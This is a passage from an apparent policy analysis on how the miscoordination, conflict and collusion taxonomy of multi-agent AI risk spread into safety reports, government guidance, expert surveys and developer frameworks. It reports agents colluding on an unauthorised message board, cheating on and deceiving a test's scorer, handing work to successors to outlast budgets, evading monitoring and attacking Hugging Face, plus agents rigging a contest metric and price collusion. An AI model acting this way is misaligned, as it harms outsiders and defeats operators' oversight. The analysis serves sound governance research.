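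The team ran this experiment 120 times per model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. This is mildly encouraging, since Hammond and colleagues had feared that conflict would get worse as models improved. However, the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and in a real company much of the damage would be done by then.

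Some of the truces are hard to classify. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. One agent's written reasoning showed it looking for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language. A company that owned all three agents would probably welcome the contest, but a user whose agent had agreed to drop its task might call it collusion.

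The team also gave agents a job queue with limited capacity, like the computing cluster that a software company's coding agents share. In one run, the agents submitted 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. This is also conflict because, as at GovSim's fishing lake, every agent would have done better if all had shown restraint. Another experiment, in which 45 agents hunted for software flaws together, measures what a team of agents can achieve but not any of the three failures.

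All this is research, and Anthropic doesn't make model releases depend on the results. System cards, the reports on abilities and risks that developers publish with new models, are more closely tied to release decisions. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compares a team of agents with a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The team scored 86.57% and the best single agent scored 83.73%. This is a small gain on the same task, so it doesn't count as uptake under the scope rule.

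The same card may contain more relevant evidence. According to ypyl's (2026) brief summary, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, the model's drive to win led to price collusion, among other problems. This would count as the third step for collusion if the other sellers were AI agents, but the summary doesn't identify them, and it is a much weaker source than the card.

### The attack on Hugging Face

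In these experiments, the researchers arranged contact between the agents or at least placed them where they were likely to encounter each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents made contact against the company's wishes.

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult hacking test, and each was supposed to work independently. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The model behind the incident was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

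According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the outside investigation, the agents helped each other cheat on the test and spent days trying to deceive the program that scored it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined in.

Axios reports that the agent that created the board was running out of its computing budget, so it handed its work to a successor with more resources. The successor assigned jobs to other agents, and the group developed its own management rules. OpenAI's monitoring doesn't seem to have caught the attack in time. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the company apparently learned that its agents had hacked an outside firm only when Hugging Face disclosed it.

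The outside evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms for access and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The objection is reasonable, but evidence from outside investigators who can read the agents' messages is still much better than a company's word alone.

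### Collusion or emergent agency

The incident is a clear case of collusion as Hammond and colleagues use the word, because the agents cooperated and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted them to. It also fits the narrower Shanghai definition, since the agents worked together to get round the rules of the test. It is a better example than the laboratory's own experiment, in which the researchers provided both the criminal goal and the channel for messages.

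Miscoordination doesn't fit, because the agents coordinated well. There was much conflict in the everyday sense, but it was between the agents and the two companies, while the agents largely shared an aim.

The incident's fit with the scope rule is less clear, because a single agent might have done something similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* lists four patterns of misalignment that OpenAI blamed for the incident. Two of them, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly), can occur in an agent working alone. The other two, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals, require more than one agent, so the incident falls only partly within the taxonomy.

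Some of what the group added was emergent agency, the risk factor in which a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. Because each agent could pass its work to the next, the project could outlast any single agent's computing budget. Hundreds of agents dividing up the jobs could also attempt things that would have been too much for one.

There is much less evidence that the group had a goal of its own. Agents adopted goals from one another, but a goal that spreads to hundreds of agents still began with one of them. The group also did not control everyone who came into contact with it. The LessWrong discussion quotes a case in which an agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

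Both labels can be right, because a risk factor is a condition that leads to a failure. The best description is probably collusion that emergent abilities made more effective, among agents that already tended to cheat individually.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's comparison of fraudsters with and without coordination suggests how to measure each part. OpenAI could repeat the hacking test in a safe environment, using the same model but preventing the agents from communicating, and count how many attempt an attack. The thousands of agents that never joined the message board already provide a rough comparison, but not a fair one, because agents that sought out other agents may have been more willing to break rules from the start.

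### How much one incident proves

About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, but this figure is not a reliable estimate of how often agents collude. The agents read each other's messages and adopted each other's goals, so their decisions were not independent. The incident is therefore closer to a single observation, even though it involved 700 agents. If OpenAI had run the same test again, the agents might not have created a board, or thousands might have joined it.

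The incident shows that language-model agents can collude against their operator and harm an outsider without anyone telling them to. Estimating how often this happens would require records of many tests, including ones where nothing went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, but the article doesn't report how many involved groups of agents.

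The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report stated that evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems was limited. The incident does not strictly contradict this, because OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased research model that no customer was using. The difficulty of the test may also have made the agents more likely to cheat than they would be in ordinary work. OpenAI ran all the agents, so the incident provides little evidence about how agents from rival companies would treat each other.

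But people usually ask for evidence from deployment because a simulation can't show whether anyone would actually be harmed. This attack harmed a real company, and the next edition can cite it.

Agents may also have come into conflict in real use. Anthropic writes that a behaviour it observed in deployment inspired its experiment with the three programming languages. It doesn't say how often this happened or whether anyone lost work because of it.

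## Comparison cases: agent guidance, research consensus and expert surveys

The leading developers' safety frameworks leave out miscoordination, conflict and collusion. This omission is more significant because, since 2025, scientists and government bodies have written about failures between agents, mostly in guidance for organisations that deploy them.

### A research consensus that turned to agents

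The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came from a conference Singapore held in April 2025, two months after the Multi-Agent Risks report appeared. It divided research into three areas: assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling systems after release. A second conference led to a new edition in July 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The new edition added societal resilience as a fourth area. The 2025 edition had covered research priorities but not how companies should run their agents. In 2026 the contributors also wrote a companion report on managing the risks of agents, an addition they attribute to the sharp rise in the use of agents during 2025.

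Multi-agent stability is one of the companion report's ten principles. A system is stable if it can withstand failures that come from interactions between agents rather than from any single agent. The definition mentions coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades. A later passage adds conflict and collusion, and credits the Cooperative AI Foundation's report with identifying these and miscoordination as three failure modes. All three categories therefore reach the third step on the scale used here, with attribution.

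The companion report also cites Hammond and colleagues for the points that testers usually assume a model's attacker will be human, and so overlook attacks by other agents, and that commercial secrecy makes it hard for companies to test their agents together. Few of the other documents discussed so far address this obstacle to joint testing, which matters more in practice than the names of the categories.

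Under the principle, agent developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information. They should also work out how problems could spread, including errors that build up and faults in a component that several agents rely on. Deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, should test how the agents behave together, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation.

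Suppose a retailer's pricing agent cuts prices when stock is high, and its purchasing agent buys more when sales rise. Each rule is sensible, but together they create a loop in which high stock lowers prices, lower prices raise sales, and higher sales lead to even more stock. The retailer could test each agent alone for months without finding this loop.

The practical guidance for this principle includes no actions for model developers, which is surprising because the principle just before it, on resisting attacks, includes an instruction for them to test their models before release. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the consensus, so people at these companies know about the three categories or could easily have learned of them. Their participation doesn't commit their employers to anything, though, and the contributors describe the consensus as scientific,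 not as a policy document, so it creates no duty.

Most of the remedies in the companion report are ways to contain a problem. Anthropic's Managed Agents system, for example, limits how many times agents can pass work down a chain. If every agent can delegate to five others, a mistaken instruction can reach at most

$$1 + 5 + 5^2 = 31$$

agents with two levels of delegation, counting the first agent, but 781 with four levels. Tencent Cloud isolates agents from one another on the network and runs each on its own operating system kernel, so that a failure in one doesn't bring down its neighbours.

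Such limits are useful against cascading errors. Network isolation could also stop a company's own agents from colluding the way OpenAI's agents did on their message board. But it can't stop two sellers' pricing agents from colluding, because they have to see market prices to do their jobs. A limit on delegation also doesn't help two negotiating agents reach a deal.

The main report of the 2026 edition also covers groups of agents. Its priorities include adversarial tests of several agents working together, monitoring that could detect coordinated misuse by groups of agents after release, and ways to check oversight that developers have delegated to AI systems. The contributors worry that people may not understand how this delegated oversight works. Collusion between the overseer and the model it watches would be an equally good reason for research on these checks.

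### Cascades come first in government guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May. According to the companion report, the framework warns in general terms that coordination among agents can have unpredictable outcomes and cascading effects.

The framework's more specific advice concerns how agents run. Organisations should check after deployment that an agent still works as expected and that changes in the model or its surroundings haven't disrupted it. In a case study of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, the authority recommends that kill switches run on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. An organisation could use such switches to stop a whole group of its own agents, but it would first have to notice that something was wrong with the group.

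*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists Singapore's framework and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* among the reputable guidance on governing single agents. The second document, by Australia's cyber security agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, also emphasises emergent behaviour and cascading failures among agents.

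A research report on agent safety from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, comes closer to the multi-agent risk categories. It has a separate threat category for multi-agent systems, which includes hallucinations spreading from agent to agent, "conflict deadlock" and resource overload.

"Conflict deadlock" could be either miscoordination or conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense. It is miscoordination if two agents with the same goal each wait for the other to finish, and conflict if the agents refuse to give way because their owners want different things. Both are failures between agents, so the report reaches the third step for at least one category. Resource overload could also be conflict, as when Anthropic's agents flooded their job queue.

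The committee is also developing a specification for agent safety, which could have more effect than a research report. However, it is organised around a single agent's perception, planning, memory and action, so it could easily leave out interactions between agents.

### Australia's map of who can act

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two reports on groups of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2025) covers agents that an organisation controls. It explains that governing each agent separately is not enough, because interactions between agents create new failures and amplify existing ones, and some failures can't be traced to any individual agent.

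The Australian government then commissioned a follow-up on agents that interact across organisations. Reid and colleagues completed it in August 2026. The official summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), groups the failures into four types that overlap with the three categories but don't match them exactly.

| Type of failure | What it covers | Nearest category in the Multi-Agent Risks report |
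|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Misread messages and faulty handoffs between cooperating agents | Miscoordination |
| Propagation and contagion | The spread of errors, false beliefs, sensitive data or malicious instructions | None, though network effects are a risk factor |
| Strategic and incentive failures | Harm from agents that serve parties with different interests | Conflict and collusion |
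| Infrastructure and environment failures | Damaged infrastructure, unstable markets and depleted shared resources | Partly conflict |

The Australian scheme groups conflict with collusion because both come from divergent interests. But better communication, which may help agents avoid a damaging conflict, would also help sellers fix prices.

All three categories reach the third step. The department's summary doesn't credit the Multi-Agent Risks report for any of them. Reid and colleagues do cite the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for the general point that interactions between agents bring further risks, and that edition credits Hammond and colleagues.

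### Three degrees of control

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains that the possible responses to a failure depend on who controls the agents. One organisation may control all of them, as with coding agents on a private codebase. Several organisations may agree on common rules for a shared environment, such as an online marketplace. Or the agents may interact on the open internet, where nobody is in charge.

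Even agents that belong to one organisation can fail badly together. In a public experiment, an agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and been corrupted, and they all started trying to recover it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

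The summary uses the story to illustrate propagation. If all the agents shared an objective, the story is also a case of miscoordination, because they would have achieved more by continuing their work. The suggested controls include fixed message formats, an agent that keeps the others on task, and checkpoints that let the organisation restore the system to an earlier state.

Another suggestion is to use a mixture of models, since copies of one model tend to share blind spots. This may reduce one risk but increase another, because different models may clash, as they did in Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment. The models in that experiment couldn't communicate, so a mixed team may do better if its agents can, but an organisation should test this before relying on a mixture to keep its agents safe.

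Conflict and collusion become major concerns when several organisations are involved. The summary describes two sellers' agents that each raise a price by $1, see that the other has matched the rise, and plan to raise it again. Neither seller told its agent to collude, and the agents never exchanged a message.

Organisations that share a marketplace can agree to pool their monitoring data and look for synchronised price changes or suspicious bids. They can install circuit breakers that halt trading when a pattern looks like collusion. They can also run honeypot tests, telling agents that nobody is monitoring them and checking whether their behaviour changes. A change would suggest that the agents might communicate in secret.

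False alarms would be a problem for the circuit breakers, since honest sellers also raise prices together when their costs go up. To take invented figures, suppose that agents collude in 10 of 1,000 markets, and that an alarm goes off in 90% of the markets with collusion and 10% of the honest ones. The share of alarms that are correct is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 990} = \frac{9}{108} \approx 8\%.$$

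An alarm like this is a good reason to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning, but not to shut down a market.

On the open internet, an organisation can restrict its agent to narrow tasks, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs identity registers and reputation systems, which are not yet widely established. Without them, one malicious agent could pose as many and vouch for itself. The proposed remedy of linking each agent's identity to its principal is close to the agent IDs that Hammond and colleagues recommended.

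The weakest part of this scheme is its treatment of agents under one organisation. It lists miscoordination and the spread of errors as the main concerns there, and emphasises collusion only when other organisations are involved. Yet the agents that colluded in the attack on Hugging Face, weeks before the report came out, all belonged to OpenAI.

Reid and colleagues write for policymakers, researchers and organisations that deploy agents, but they don't tell any of them what to do. They offer deployers controls to choose from and show policymakers where no existing organisation can act, but make no policy recommendations. The government adds that publishing the report doesn't commit it to any course of action. The report therefore creates no duty, although its advice on collusion is much more detailed than anything in the EU Code.

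The authors also consulted companies about how they use agents and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, apart from coding tools that hand parts of a job to worker agents. Agents serving different people may still encounter each other in shared documents, calendars or code. The consultations covered only a selection of companies, but they suggest that the guidance on multi-agent systems is ahead of most businesses' practice. Caution about agents in general, rather than neglect of how they interact, may explain why few businesses have adopted multi-agent controls.

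### Where experts rank multi-agent risks

A document's authors can describe a risk without thinking it urgent. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. The list came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which MIT Sloan describes as a living database of more than 1,700 risks. Multi-agent risks are number 7.6 in the repository's classification, under failures and limitations of AI systems.

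The definition of 7.6 covers incentives that can lead to "conflict or collusion", as well as cascading failures, selection pressures, new security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information and trust. It doesn't mention miscoordination. The items after "conflict or collusion" closely resemble the risk factors in the Multi-Agent Risks report, but Saeri and colleagues take the definition from the repository and don't cite Hammond and colleagues for it.

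The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then can revise their answers. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, except when naming their overall top concerns. For multi-agent risks, 109 of them claimed expertise, compared with 84 for cyberattacks and weapons.

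For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If $p_k$ is the probability given to level $k$, the expected severity is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k.$$

An expert who assigned probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 30% and 10% to the five severity levels, in that order, would have an expected severity of 3.1. The experts gave probabilities for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

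Assuming no new efforts, the five risks rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, cyberattacks and weapons, concentration of power, and false information, with average scores between 3.44 and 3.49. Multi-agent risks weren't among them, so their average score was at most 3.44.

Saeri and colleagues report that in the second scenario, which assumes pragmatic efforts, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five risks remained above 10%. Multi-agent risks were not among the five, so their estimate lies between 5% and 10%, a narrower range than the first scenario allows. Misaligned AI, at 9%, is in the same range.

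Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion would count as "catastrophic" here, so the word doesn't have to mean a war between AI systems. If collusion between agents added slightly more than 2% to the price of contracts worth $1 trillion a year, the added cost would exceed $100 billion in five years. Anthropic's policy sets a much higher threshold for the word, so the two uses are not comparable.

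The probabilities are also rough. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts, and they may have chosen the fields they judged because those fields worried them. The single rating for 7.6 combines conflict and collusion with cascades and security problems, so it can't show which of these the experts feared. The last round took place eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, which might well have changed some answers.

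### A risk of its own or a cause of others

The experts' comments help explain why multi-agent risks may not have scored higher. One expert wrote that interactions between agents are more a catalyst of other risks than a separate risk. The EU Code similarly lists collusion as a source of systemic risk. On this view, if a group of agents broke into a company's computers, the break-in could count as a cyberattack, and the rating for multi-agent risks would understate how much the agents' interaction mattered.

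Other experts disagreed. One worried less about a single very powerful system than about many capable agents working together faster than people could intervene. Another expected society to depend on millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody had planned, and thought that by then people couldn't simply switch them off. The researchers selected these comments to show different kinds of reasoning, so we can't tell from them how many experts held each view.

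Experts also rated how responsible each of seven groups is for dealing with each risk. For nearly all 24 risks, they gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose models and to governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They gave low ratings to the public and other people affected by AI, even though they considered them among the most vulnerable.

This is in tension with Singapore's guidance, which makes agent developers and deployers responsible for multi-agent stability. The experts started with model developers mainly because those developers' design choices affect everything built on a model. That argument is strong if the model itself tends to collude, but much weaker if a failure depends on which agents happen to interact, because the model's developer may have no control over that.

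The survey can't settle the question, because Saeri and colleagues used a single rating for whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to, and whether it contributes to the harm. A model developer might deserve a high score for obligation and a low one for ability. One expert suggested targeting the infrastructure providers that carry traffic between agents instead, since they could require authentication for sensitive requests. Saeri and colleagues cite these providers' responsibility for multi-agent risks as an example of a disagreement about values that more data wouldn't resolve.

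A high rating also doesn't predict that companies will adopt a policy. Environmental harm stayed at 12% in the scenario with pragmatic efforts, and inequality and unemployment at 11%, yet Anthropic, Google and OpenAI track neither in their safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google, but not OpenAI, have a threshold for misalignment, which the experts rated lower. The companies evidently choose risks partly by what they think a developer can control. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take multi-agent risks seriously, but it didn't cover whether any particular rule would work or whether anyone had adopted one.

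### Does guidance on deployment go further?

The scores only partly support the impression from these cases that the categories have made more progress in guidance for organisations that use agents than in rules for the most advanced models.

| Document | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, companion report | Named | Named | Named |
| Singapore's agentic framework | General mention | General mention | General mention |
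| Australian report on multi-agent systems | Named | Named | Named |
| MIT subdomain 7.6 | General mention | Named | Named |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Weak duty | Weak duty | Weak duty |
| Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's frameworks | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Of the documents here, only the Code, which applies to advanced models, reaches the duty step. The claim therefore holds when the comparison is with the companies' own frameworks, but not when it is with regulation. Deployment guidance does give more practical detail. The Australian report explains how deployers can look for collusion in a shared market, while the Code requires signatories to consider collusion but doesn't advise them on how to test for it.

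The choice of documents explains part of the difference. A long report on groups of agents has to describe how such groups fail, whereas a framework on severe risks from models has many other subjects to cover. But subject matter doesn't explain all of it, because Singapore's framework is also about agents and seems to describe no multi-agent failures beyond cascades and unpredictable outcomes.

Control over the agents probably matters more. A deployer decides which agents work together and can quickly change the arrangement, whereas thresholds for a single model are poorly suited to failures that depend on which other agents are present. This also helps explain why guidance for deployers focuses on handoffs and cascades, since these failures occur among an organisation's own agents and cost it money. Price collusion may earn the organisation money, so voluntary advice is least likely to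 prevent it.

The EU's AI Office could use the detailed guidance to make the Code's duty more useful, and could recommend honeypot tests and shared monitoring for models that negotiate or set prices. Companies would then have a concrete way to examine collusion, and the office would have something to compare their reports against.

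## Whether the Multi-Agent Risks report caused the uptake

Several of these documents name miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but that alone doesn't show that the categories came from the Multi-Agent Risks report. The report was very probably the source for the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report and for the 2026 Singapore Consensus. At least in its published form, the report can't have been the source for the EU Code, and it has had no visible influence on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

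Even if the report supplied the vocabulary, it may not have changed anyone's mind, since people writing about AI agents in 2026 would probably have warned about interactions between agents anyway. The report caused the uptake only if the documents would have been different without it, and the evidence for that is indirect.

### Four tests of influence

The simplest test is date order. A document that predates the published report can't have drawn on it, though Lewis Hammond and colleagues could still have influenced that document while they were writing the report. In a 2023 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, Hammond previewed a "forthcoming report" on failure modes and risk factors. In another early talk, he said that he and his colleagues planned to propose multi-agent evaluations to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government was then setting up. A later date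 proves even less, because many documents on AI have come out since the report was published in February 2025.

A citation shows that a document's writers knew of the report, but they may have added the citation after completing their argument. People often write a sentence first and look for a reference afterwards, and expert reviewers tend to recommend work they know, including their own.

Where a document does not cite the report, distinctive wording can help show where its categories came from. "Conflict" is too common to be evidence on its own, but "miscoordination" is rare, and finding it beside "conflict" and "collusion" suggests a common origin. That origin need not be the published report, because the Code's drafters used all three terms in December 2024, two months before the report came out.

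Shared people are the easiest evidence to over-read, because AI safety is a small field and the same experts turn up in many places. The Multi-Agent Risks report has 44 authors, and the 2026 edition of the Safety Report thanks about 70 informal reviewers. If both groups had been random draws from a pool of 1,000 specialists, the expected number of people in common would be

$$\frac{44 \times 70}{1000} \approx 3.$$

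The actual overlap is four people. The pool of 1,000 is a guess, and nobody picks reviewers at random, but an overlap of this size could easily occur without any influence. Knowing what each of the four did is more useful.

| Document | Date order | Citation for the categories | All three terms together | Shared people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2026 edition | One year later | Yes | Yes | One writer, one senior adviser, four informal reviewers |
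| EU Code | Terms in place two months earlier | No | Yes | One vice-chair |
| Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's frameworks | Revised later | No | No | Shared employers at Google and Anthropic |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 edition | 17 months later | Yes | Yes | Two contributors |

The Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus pass all four tests. The Code fails on date and citation but passes on wording. Its wording could match because the terms had circulated before publication or because the drafters took them from older research.

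### Who worked on both

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a co-author of the Multi-Agent Risks report, was one of 24 members of the 2026 Safety Report's writing group, according to the contributor list of Bengio and colleagues. Vincent Conitzer was one of 24 senior advisers. Hammond, Alan Chan, Chandler Smith and Adam Gleave were informal reviewers.

Among the people who worked on both reports, those who contributed most to Multi-Agent Risks had the least say over the Safety Report. Multi-Agent Risks lists its authors in groups, ordered roughly by how much each group contributed. Hammond comes first as lead author, followed by a group of organisers that includes Chan and Smith. Kasirzadeh, Conitzer and Gleave are in the last group, the advisers. Kasirzadeh was the only person on both reports who had a writing role on the Safety Report, so its one shared writer was not a main contributor to the taxonomy.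 She may also have worked on an unrelated section, since the Safety Report's contributor list doesn't match writers to sections.

The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) also links the 2026 edition to the Multi-Agent Risks report. Its staff ran the edition's secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and members of the UK institute had taken part in the discussions from which the Multi-Agent Risks report grew. The secretariat's staff could easily have told the writers about relevant work, although a secretariat doesn't decide what a report says.

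Anka Reuel, another co-author, was a vice-chair for the Code and is named on both the final chapter by Samwald and colleagues and the European Commission's first draft. But she helped lead Working Group 4, on governance measures, while Working Group 2, on identifying and assessing risks, was responsible for the list of risk sources. The groups worked closely together, so she could still have suggested the terms.

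The dates give little support to that idea. Reuel was already a vice-chair in November 2024, when the first draft mentioned collusion but neither of the other two categories. She could have imported the whole taxonomy then if she had wanted to. Participants had until 28 November to send written comments, and all three terms were in the draft of 19 December, so a comment from outside the drafting team is at least as likely an explanation. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports around 1,000 stakeholders in the working groups and provider workshops, many of whom could have sent one.

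Someone probably had to suggest writing about models that fail to coordinate with one another. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the AI Act as a product safety type of law, and such laws usually concern whether a given product is safe. A drafter who only followed legal habit would have had little reason to include coordination failures between models.

The companies' frameworks help test whether organisations are more likely to adopt the report's categories when their staff helped write it. Seven of the 44 authors were affiliated with Google DeepMind, including Joel Leibo and Iason Gabriel. Akbir Khan was at Anthropic, but he did most of his work on the report while at the Cooperative AI Foundation. Neither company's framework contains the categories. Google does use the phrase "structural risks", but the paper by Shah and colleagues is enough to explain that.

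A shared employer is a much weaker link than a shared author, since a large company's policy team can ignore a problem that its research team studies. There is no sign that any of these eight people helped write a framework. But Google's framework has no sentence on collusion even though seven co-authors worked there, so one vice-chair in a different working group is a poor explanation for the Code.

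### Persuaded readers or travelling authors

The Multi-Agent Risks report may have persuaded people who had no part in it to use its terms in the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Or its authors may have been invited to help with those documents and brought their own terms with them.

The second reading fits the Singapore Consensus fairly well, because Chan and Gleave were both contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). However, there were more than 100 contributors, and neither Chan nor Gleave was a lead writer. Two of the lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had also worked on the 2026 Safety Report, Casper in the writing group and Mindermann as an adviser to the chair. They might have come across the categories there.

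The Safety Report's errors count against the second reading. The Safety Report uses the shared-resource example for both miscoordination and conflict, and it leaves collusion out of its discussion of AI overseers. Someone who had spent two years separating miscoordination from conflict would probably not have made these mistakes. The text looks more like the work of someone who had read the Multi-Agent Risks report, found it useful and borrowed its main terms. The informal reviewers may have drawn attention to the Multi-Agent Risks report, but they evidently did not control the final text.

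A better way to separate the readings is to look for uptake where no co-author was involved. None of the report's 44 authors lists Shanghai AI Laboratory as an affiliation, yet the laboratory's chapter on collusion cites the report. This is the clearest case of the report influencing an organization without a co-author, although the laboratory used its own definition.

The Gradient Institute, whose report for the Australian government covers all three categories, isn't among the affiliations either. But it was a civil society reviewer of the 2026 Safety Report, so its staff may have seen the terms there before publication. If so, the influence on the Australian report was indirect and wouldn't show up in citations.

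Both readings are partly right, but persuasion has somewhat more support. Co-authors could recommend the Multi-Agent Risks report to the Safety Report's writers, who were free to ignore them. Such a recommendation would be more than self-promotion, because a scientific synthesis is supposed to find relevant work by asking specialists to review a draft.

The Code, the 2026 Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus have so many people in common that they are much weaker evidence of broad acceptance than three documents by people with no connection to each other would be. Five of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs named in the Code's first draft also worked on the 2026 Safety Report: Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Privitera, Marietje Schaake and Markus Anderljung. Bengio also sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus.

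### What else could explain it

AI agents became far more common just as the report came out. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) says that OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Anyone writing about AI risk in 2026 therefore had good reason to discuss agents, even if they had not read the report.

Hammond and colleagues attributed the neglect of multi-agent risks partly to advanced multi-agent systems still being rare, or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. This implies that some of the attention would have come even without the report, once such systems spread.

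The spread of agents can't be the whole explanation. Developers built the agents and used large numbers of them internally, so the spread affected them at least as much as anyone else, yet they left the categories out of their frameworks. It also doesn't explain the choice of words, since a writer who had only noticed how common agents were could have warned only about "unpredictable interactions". Most likely, the spread of agents made people want a passage on the subject, and the report gave some of them a ready way to organise it.

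Some of these ideas may have come from computer security instead. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security flaws in web software, has also published one for agentic applications. Security specialists typically start with an attacker, such as one who hijacks an agent to send malicious instructions to other agents. This approach leads naturally to warnings about contagion and cascading failures, which are prominent in the government guidance from Singapore and Australia. It is less likely to lead to warnings about conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, since two loyal agents can ruin a shared resource without any attacker. Security work could therefore account for many of the general mentions, but it is a weaker explanation where all three failures appear together.

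The ideas are older than the report. Jesse Clifton's research agenda came out in 2020, the same year that Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out open problems in cooperative AI and Andrew Critch and David Krueger discussed the risks of having many AI systems serve many people. Hammond and colleagues cite the last two works for their point that alignment alone won't prevent conflict.

These agendas could also have influenced recent documents through people involved in both. Clifton helped organise the Multi-Agent Risks report, and Dafoe informally reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. Without the Multi-Agent Risks report, Dafoe might have recommended his own paper, and the Safety Report might have contained a similar warning.

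It is much less clear that the agendas had reached governance documents before 2025. The best candidate is the Code, since its drafters used all three terms in 2024, but neither of that year's drafts credits the agendas for them. In the second draft from the European Commission, the drafters gave four examples of the international guidance they had used to check whether a risk was widely recognised: the interim version of the Safety Report, and guidance from the G7's Hiroshima process, the United Nations and the OECD. A research agenda would not have belonged on that list, so the absence of one proves little. Still, the agendas had four years to become a standard reference for policymakers, and there is no clear sign that they did.

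The report could still affect the Code indirectly through the same list. If drafters in a future review also consider whether international guidance recognises a risk, they will find miscoordination, conflict and collusion in the 2026 Safety Report. They could then treat the categories as established without reading the Multi-Agent Risks report.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it harder to attribute later uptake to the report. On 26 August, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a blog post on lessons from recent multi-agent safety incidents, and it published the memo on governance a week later. A regulator who adds a rule on collusion after that summer may be responding to the foundation's work, but could equally be responding to news coverage of the attack. The best period for judging the report's own effect is therefore February 2025 to July 2026.

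### When silence counts as evidence

None of the three leading developers has put the categories into its framework, but the report may still have influenced them. The omission implies a lack of influence only if influence would have led to a change in the framework. For that, the people who drafted the framework must have known about the report and had an opportunity to revise the text afterwards, and the risks must belong in such a document. A company that took the report seriously must also have been likely to respond in its framework rather than elsewhere, such as in its research programme.

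Bayes' rule shows how much depends on these conditions. Let $s_1$ be the probability that a framework omits the categories if the report persuaded the company, and $s_0$ the probability that it omits them if the report did not. Then

$$\text{odds of persuasion after the omission} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

Suppose there was a 50% chance that a company had been persuaded, and that an unpersuaded company would leave the categories out 98% of the time. If a persuaded company would leave them out only 20% of the time, the omission lowers the probability of persuasion to about 17%. If a persuaded company would leave them out 80% of the time, the omission lowers it only to about 45%, which makes it very weak evidence. These figures are invented, but they show why a persuaded company's possible reasons for leaving the categories out deserve a closer look.

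Lack of time is a weak explanation for Google and Anthropic, whose latest safety frameworks came out 14 and 17 months after the report, respectively. It is a better explanation for OpenAI, because its current framework came out only two months after the report, and such documents take time to draft and approve.

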